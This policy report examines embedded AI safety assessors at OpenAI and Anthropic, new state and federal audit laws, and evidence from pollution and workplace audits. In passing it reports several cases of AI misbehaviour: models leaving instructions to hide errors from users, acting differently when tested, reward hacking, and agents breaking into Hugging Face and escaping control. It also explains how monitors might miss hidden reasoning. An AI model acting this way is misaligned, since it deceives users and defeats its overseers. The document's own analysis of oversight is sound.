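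SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after this review. Under the present terms, though, Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise in September. Anthropic has good reason to redact details of how to make a weapon, but it could do that without a right to approve the whole review.

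Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic chose METR and can still end the arrangement, while a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have their own agreement, covering a different subject. OpenAI says assessors receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Nearly all of the work concerns alignment, and none of the four is assigned to investigate the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI had admitted to California.

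Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. METR may study checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, along with records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within this run. OpenAI and METR have "preliminarily agreed" on a broader assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

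Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to measure alignment after the later stages of training. Transluce wants to know how well these tests capture problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The two organisations also intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would give Transluce access to more models and let it see how test results affect release decisions.

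Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps repair a model is badly placed to assess it independently.

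The agreements contain more detail about access than about money. OpenAI will supply Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing power they need for testing, and METR's standard policy is to take no fees from developers.

### How Apollo's agreement works

Apollo will assess four claims by OpenAI: that training did not give its models an incentive to subvert their controls, that the models do not try to subvert them in demanding tests, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three. Both are to describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

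All four claims are hard to confirm. A single clear case of subversion would refute the claim about internal use, but no search can prove there was none. The other claims also depend on the one about detection, because clean records from tests and internal use are weak evidence if a model can plan to subvert its controls without leaving reasoning that a monitor would recognise. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors from users. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI also found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

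Apollo will get information that an outside tester could not. It may read the relevant code and training data, see the models' available reasoning and the rewards they received, and query intermediate checkpoints. Apollo could use the rewards to look for cases where a model hid a mistake and received a high score for it, which would be direct evidence of a bad incentive. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites a similar point from John Steidley, chief of staff at the AI safety group Palisade Research. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, only someone with the training data can tell whether its developer trained it to pass.

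Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. Even within that scope, OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it could make the company look bad. Apollo must largely trust OpenAI to apply this rule honestly, since Apollo cannot inspect a withheld file to check whether the stated reason is the real one.

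Suppose Apollo finds that part of OpenAI's training process rewarded models for hiding errors. It can publish the conclusion that training gave the models an incentive to subvert their controls. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, perhaps including how the reward worked and how often the problem occurred. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to judge the finding. Customers would learn that one of OpenAI's main safety claims was false, but other researchers could not check Apollo's reasoning or look for the same fault in their own models.

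A finding that came from an employee would be harder to publish. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks, the rule on conversations with employees would let Apollo publish this only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo had its own proof, such as the monitor's logs. Apollo might have no right to see those logs if the two weeks fell outside the agreed period. It could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to attest, but they might never learn that the monitor had been off.

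The attestation rule has a legitimate purpose. Employees can be mistaken, exaggerate or repeat rumours, and a published report should not rest on an unchecked remark. A journalist or a court would normally check such a remark by seeking a second witness or a document, but Apollo can do this only within OpenAI's limits on access to people and records.

Apollo considers the pilot an ambitious first step but still wants employee-level access, including to all relevant data, logs and documents. OpenAI has at least let Apollo publicly explain the conditions of its work, so readers will be able to see where that work was limited.

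### Withheld evidence and withheld conclusions

Removing the instructions for an attack from a report is different from blocking the report's conclusion, though people on both sides of the argument over editorial control often treat all redactions alike. If a developer removes only the instructions, readers still learn that the attack works. They must take the auditor's word for it, but they can demand a repair or choose another product. If the developer blocks the conclusion, readers have nothing to act on and may not even know that an assessment took place.

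| Assessor | Can the developer block an unfavourable conclusion? | What can it do to the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | Require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes, because SecureBio needs approval to publish | Withhold it along with the review |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not simply for being unfavourable, but a finding from employees needs attestation or independent proof | Ask for redactions, whose effect Apollo may explain |
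| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes in effect, for models used only internally | Keep results about those models from the public |

thezvi reports the restriction on Transluce, which could matter more than its place in a short pilot suggests. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI did not plan to release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests worked for public models and failed for a model like that one, it could tell OpenAI but not the companies that the model's agents might attack. Trade secrecy is a weak reason for this. Transluce could say that the tests had missed deception in an internal model without revealing how OpenAI built it.

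A right to publish every conclusion covers only the questions an assessor is allowed to investigate. If OpenAI never asks anyone to investigate how its managers handled the June 27 alert, it will have no finding to suppress. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. Some variation makes sense, because Goodfire needs to see inside the models and Transluce needs test results. The problem is that a question is assigned to an assessor only if OpenAI consents.

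### The criticism and OpenAI's answer

The announcement disappointed many AI safety researchers, who compared it with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She also said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. The Hugging Face investigation supports this last point, since one possible explanation for the agents' cooperation came from an OpenAI researcher and not from the records of the attack.

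METR's assignment drew particular criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as an example. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, called the details "extremely narrow" for this reason, but thought the four projects were reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treated them as a first step. thezvi also points out that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which California has accused the company of failing to do.

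OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company would share what it learned to help establish best practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that mattered most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its announcement linked the programme to the voluntary White House Accord that developers had signed in September, but did not mention Altman's pledge.

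The lack of standards explains why OpenAI would start with pilots, but not why they fall so far short of Anthropic's arrangement with METR, since Anthropic and METR faced the same lack of standards a month earlier. Their arrangement shows that a frontier developer can give outsiders broad access and a right to publish without any publicly known leak, though it has been tested for only about six weeks. In fairness to OpenAI, Anthropic has given this access only to METR, and SecureBio's terms are in one respect worse than Apollo's.

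TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo and many other researchers believe outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Assessors stand to gain from this argument. But OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' message board on June 27 and let the test run. To help, an outsider who saw the same alert would have had to recognise that it was more serious than the staff thought and persuade someone with the authority to stop the test. None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to halt a test.

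### The three dismissals

The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All had been closely involved with METR's August report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI said it dismissed them for some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration.

The three say that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and that the company is retreating from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw external auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He wrote that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given that Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

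Balesni is a valuable witness to those negotiations because he was inside the company when they took place. He also has a grievance against it, but his account agrees with what OpenAI later announced, and the gap between the promise and the contracts can be seen without relying on him. The dismissals are much harder to assess. An outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, who received it, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. The researchers may have broken a real confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more strictly because the information was embarrassing, but the public evidence does not establish either.

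The dismissals may make the assessors' work harder, whatever the reason for them. An employee deciding whether to tell Apollo about a problem now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing information with outside safety researchers. Apollo's terms also require it to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches its team but is not on the approved list, Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI chooses who is on the list, although Apollo can suggest names. The people most worried about a safety failure may therefore have to identify themselves to their employer before they can describe it to Apollo. METR's proposal for private interviews would remove that obstacle, but it would give a company less protection against an employee who passed on secrets unrelated to safety.

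### How much assurance these engagements can give

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 offer a way to compare the engagements. They express how much confidence an audit can justify, given what the auditors could see, how long they had and how far they relied on the developer's word:

- Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems with limited access to non-public information. It resembles the best outside testing that developers allowed when the paper came out.
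- Level 2 gives auditors deeper access and extends the audit from the models to the organisation that runs them.
- Level 3 involves sustained scrutiny in which auditors depend much less on information that the developer has selected for them.
- Level 4 is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors. It should be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

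Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They wrote before any of these contracts existed, so placing the contracts on the scale takes some judgement.

Transluce's six-week pilot fits Level 1. It could show that OpenAI's alignment tests overlook an important kind of deception, which would be useful to anyone who relies on those tests. A favourable report would show that the tests are well designed, but not that the models are safe or that managers act on bad results. The second assessment planned for 2027 would begin to address how OpenAI uses the results.

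METR's work at OpenAI examines a narrow subject in depth. If METR finds serious misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed, that will be strong evidence of a weakness in those monitors, and probably a reason to worry about other training runs that use them. If it finds nothing, readers will learn much less, because another run might use different tasks and rewards. Overall, the work is still closer to Level 1, since METR will not examine the organisation. Apollo's four months, its access to training data and its interest in internal use bring its work nearer to Level 2, but the restrictions on claims, periods and people keep it from reaching that level.

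METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to Level 2. The team can examine incidents and company practices as well as models, with roughly the same access as employees who do the same work. It should therefore be able to compare Anthropic's public commitments on safety with what its employees do. It could also notice problems nobody asked it to look for, which is unlikely under the narrower agreements.

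Higher levels would require a way to detect missing records. The August investigators found large gaps in their records by trying to match a random sample of messages to the agents that had written them. Apollo or METR could repeat this test within an agreed set of records, but the test would not reveal a second set that the company had never mentioned. Someone with broad access to internal systems is more likely to find one. But the METR team at Anthropic uses the company's hardware and reads records that the company's systems produce, so it could not rule out a determined effort to deceive it.

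More access would also require more people or better tools. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three August investigators, wrote afterwards that the AI agents they used to analyse the records often produced results that were "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports. He also said researchers lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. Apollo's team would have to leave most of the reading to AI models similar to those it is assessing, even if OpenAI gave it every log.

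## Laws and agreements that call for independent audits

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Apollo Research work inside their companies, but Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting January 1, 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the third state law on the safety of large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require independent audits. California has since passed two laws that regulate auditors, and members of Congress have proposed a national audit requirement.

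### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that exceed both the computing threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, so a start-up with a very capable model but little revenue does not need an audit. A company that later crosses these thresholds has 90 days to comply.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer sets risk thresholds, reviews safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, protects model weights and deals with models that circumvent oversight. The section also requires the developer to publish reports on new models, send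 the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

The auditor has to say whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, but not whether the framework is any good. A developer that followed a weak framework exactly could pass. The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the Act, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

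The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest" or say whether an auditor may also sell the developer consulting work. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI, so the first auditors will largely decide how thorough to be.

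Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read these on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention interviews with staff. It protects safety employees who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, such as the attorney general, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not extend this protection to reports made to the auditor.

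Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses the redactions and may make them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. It cannot remove a conclusion simply because the conclusion is unfavourable, so it would have less control over the report than Anthropic has over SecureBio's review.

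State officials may be no better informed than the public, because the Act entitles them, on request, to a version of the report "with redactions". The attorney general could sue over an improper redaction, but would have to suspect one without seeing the redacted text. But the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

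A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false or careless report, although duties under other laws still apply.

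### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026. They regulate auditors but do not require developers to be audited.

SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 1, 2028 how an auditor can become a designated "independent verification organization". The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the companies it assesses. These organisations may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on their findings. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over misrepresentations or poor security. Each will report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at particular companies.

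*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls this a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. But the law expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. A developer might still buy an audit partly to improve its position in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may treat an audit that met a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

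AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state may remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, and the state accountancy board would investigate complaints about them.

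The digest also says that auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final digest doesn't mention this restriction. An auditor could apparently give a client a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, METR and Redwood would not have had to register to investigate the Hugging Face attack, because they were not checking legal compliance.

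Virginia may follow with its own law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a state commission there must recommend legislation to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending before the Committee on Energy and Commerce. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 10, Ziosi (2026) still described the federal government as grappling with how to govern advanced AI. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have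 to reintroduce it in the next one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two kinds of outside check. One is an annual compliance audit for any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The wording closely follows Illinois's, but the auditor would also get access to staff and systems. The lower revenue threshold would cover some start-ups that Illinois leaves out.

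Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models the developer used only internally. The bill defines adequate safeguards as ones that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Insurers already struggle to characterise such risks, so two competent verifiers could reach very different conclusions.

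The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The bill does not forbid sharing drafts with the developer first, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could demand the unredacted report and its supporting evidence. The Under Secretary could also review a redaction that another official considered too broad. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The published terms for the assessors now inside OpenAI and Anthropic include no comparable way to alert the government.

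The bill would also require a developer to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. The reports would be confidential, and Congress and the president would receive anonymised annual summaries. But after an incident at one of the largest developers, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment, so OpenAI would not have been the one to decide whether outsiders investigated the July attack.

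The bill would also bar new state obligations on third-party auditing, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which names SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. If Congress passed it soon, Illinois's audits might never begin. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends a uniform national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Generally applicable state laws would still apply, presumably including the unfair-competition and nuisance laws behind California's suit against OpenAI.

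CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had endorsed the bill's requirement that an independent organisation judge whether a developer's safety protocols are adequate. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate of this kind. A spokesperson said the company had not endorsed the whole bill, which leaves its position on the emergency orders and the limits on state law unclear. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer a mandate to volunteering on its own, since a mandate would also bind its largest rivals.

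### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to test whether the controls work (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Internal teams are to address the risks they identify, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the response.

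Desai objects that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review and claim to have kept the same promise as one that gave an unaffiliated team wide access. Desai recommends minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent review of their work. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and could gain business from stricter qualifications. Her objection is still a good one, because OpenAI has already linked its four narrow pilots to the Accord.

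The Accord is a voluntary pledge with no statute behind it. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that it was legally unenforceable and that Trump had called it "morally binding". A company that falsely advertised its compliance might break consumer-protection law, which California says OpenAI broke with its assurances about testing, but one that quietly hired a weak auditor would probably face no legal consequence.

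### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the full report | What is published | What follows a false or careless audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer may pay, but not by result | Developer and auditor; officials are entitled only to a redacted copy | Summary and redacted report | No penalty for the auditor in the Act |
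| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer may pay market rates, but not by result | No rule | State criteria for auditors; no duty to publish audits | State may suspend or remove the auditor's designation |
| California AB 1405 (from its digest) | No rule | No rule | Audited company receives it | Information about registered auditors | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
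| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer may pay, but not by result | Developer and auditor; the bill is inconsistent about the Under Secretary | Summary and redacted report | No specific penalty for the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Presumably the developer, under federal conflict rules | Developer, verifier and Under Secretary; attorney general on request | Summary and redacted report | Loss of licence, but immunity from most lawsuits |
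| White House Accord (as Desai describes it) | Developer | No rule on conflicts of interest | Board committee oversees findings | No stated duty | No legal consequence under the Accord |

### Choosing a lenient auditor

A developer can decline a commissioned audit, and outsiders learn little from the refusal, since a careful company might also refuse in order to protect its trade secrets. Illinois's law requires large developers to admit an independent auditor and sets the audit's minimum scope. OpenAI's four current projects would not meet that requirement, because none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

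The developer can still look for a lenient auditor. Suppose two qualified firms charge the same fee, but one insists on reading raw monitoring logs and interviewing junior engineers, while the other reads the written policies and talks to managers. A developer that knows its monitors failed for two weeks has an obvious reason to hire the second firm. Illinois strengthens this incentive by penalising developers that break their own frameworks, since a strict auditor's report could give the attorney general the evidence for a penalty.

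The ban on fees that depend on the result does not stop a developer from paying a strict auditor in full and hiring someone else the following year, and the Act does not require the developer to explain the change. But the published report must name the audit staff and describe their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. A careful reader could learn from it that an auditor had interviewed nobody, but not what interviews would have revealed.

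Developers may have little choice of auditor at first because so few people can assess frontier models. That choice should grow as accounting and consulting firms enter the market. Desai, for example, welcomes a new product from the AICPA, an accountants' professional body, and its partner AIUC. The product combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. More competition could make audits cheaper and better, but it would also give a developer dissatisfied with its auditor more alternatives.

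A government could prevent this kind of shopping by assigning auditors, but neither Illinois nor the federal bill does so. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a second assessment to check the first, which would make it riskier to hire a lenient verifier. AB 1405's digest describes investigations of auditors' alleged misconduct, but no routine inspections like those accounting firms face.

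### Licensed private auditors and the risk of formality

Supporters of private auditing argue that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to specify the tests. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, because a list of mandatory tests written in early 2026 might well have omitted a test of whether agents in separate test environments could message each other.

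Fathom similarly argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods while the government sets one public standard and revokes the licences of those whose work fails in practice. Fathom promotes this model, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill. Ziosi also says California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. One of the report's writers works for Transluce, which conducts such assessments.

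The threat of losing a licence deters careless verifiers only if someone discovers their bad work. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless the verifier had warned the developer and recommended adequate repairs. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years. Incident reports would make the threat more credible, because the Under Secretary would receive them as well as the audit reports and could see, for example, that a verifier had approved a company's monitoring a month before the company's AI agents escaped.

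Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed verifiers. They would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model they had assessed, unless a victim could prove by clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that an earlier draft, under which states would have issued the licences, also included a liability shield. Without one, a small non-profit might refuse the work because it could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But the immunity would also cover negligence, so a verifier that carelessly missed an obvious danger would owe the victims nothing, and would risk only its licence and reputation.

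The Transparency Coalition has more confidence in reputation, and points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. That example shows that a bad audit can ruin an auditor, but also that the prospect of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

Even an honest auditor may do little more than check paperwork. Illinois lets each developer write the framework its auditor will judge it against, so a developer can make the audit easier to pass by making vague promises, such as to investigate serious alerts "promptly" rather than within an hour. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and having verifiers judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. But adequacy is so hard to measure that verifiers may just count policies, meetings and signatures.

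Such an audit could have missed the failure in OpenAI's handling of the June 27 alert. Staff identified the agents' message board but let the test continue. An auditor who checked only whether the company had detected the problem, investigated it and made a decision might have found every step satisfactory. To find the failure, the auditor would also have needed to assess whether the decision was right.

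## Measured results from pollution control, workplace safety and accounting

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. The first audits are due in 2028, so nobody can yet measure how honest the auditors will be. Economists have studied a similar arrangement among polluting factories in India and found that it produced a great deal of false reporting. They have also studied what happens when a government publicises safety violations and when a public body inspects private auditors.

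### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years, a plant cannot keep the same firm for more than three years running, and the regulator can ban an auditor for filing false reports.

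Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) established in a two-year experiment run with the regulator that these safeguards did not work (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. Taking all the required readings at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and inventing the results.

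The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
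- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits, or backchecks, to plants audited under the old system. For particulate matter (fine particles of soot and dust), auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but the backchecks found 59% over it. The auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. Across all pollutants, the compliance rate was 29 percentage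 points higher in the audits than in the backchecks.

The new system cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement cannot have come just from better firms joining the experiment. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

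Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, which lets researchers combine pollutants with different units). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

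The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was far more likely to punish large violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. An honest audit was therefore a much greater threat to a very dirty plant than to a slightly dirty one.

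### Why nobody knows which reform mattered most

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some of them to fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent numbers. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to cover the cost of measurements would still have the same reason to skip them.

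Paying auditors for accuracy is the easiest part to examine because it started a year after the other parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling from season to season, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of 2010 could also have contributed.

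The results also cover only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who did the backchecks might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. They estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive because the benefits depend on uncertain estimates of the damage pollution does.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

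The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has too few inspectors to visit most workplaces. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules. To reach more workplaces, OSHA told its regional offices in 2009 to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Each release named the workplace and described its violations, and OSHA sent it to local newspapers and trade publications.

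Publicised workplaces had much worse violations to begin with, so simply comparing them with others would be misleading. In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2020) instead used regression discontinuity, comparing workplaces with penalties just above and just below the threshold for press releases. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but it is more likely to be the subject of a press release. The method would fail if employers or inspectors could nudge penalties to one side of the threshold. OSHA never announced the threshold publicly, and an earlier draft of the paper (Johnson 2017) found no sign of penalties bunching around it.

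Johnson focused on neighbouring workplaces in the same industry, within 5 kilometres, whose managers were likely to have seen the same news. When OSHA inspected these neighbours over the next three years, it found 0.40 fewer violations on average if the original penalty had been just above the threshold rather than just below.

The 0.40 figure understates the effect of a press release, because the regional offices followed the rule loosely. According to the online appendix to Johnson's paper, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual release, about 1.68 fewer violations per inspection. Inspections of comparable neighbours found 2.3 violations on average, so this is a reduction of 73%. The division assumes that crossing the threshold affected neighbours only through the press release, which is plausible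 because nothing else important is known to have changed at the threshold.

| Distance from the original workplace | Inspections studied | Fewer violations per inspection | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 9,761 | 1.68 | 73% |
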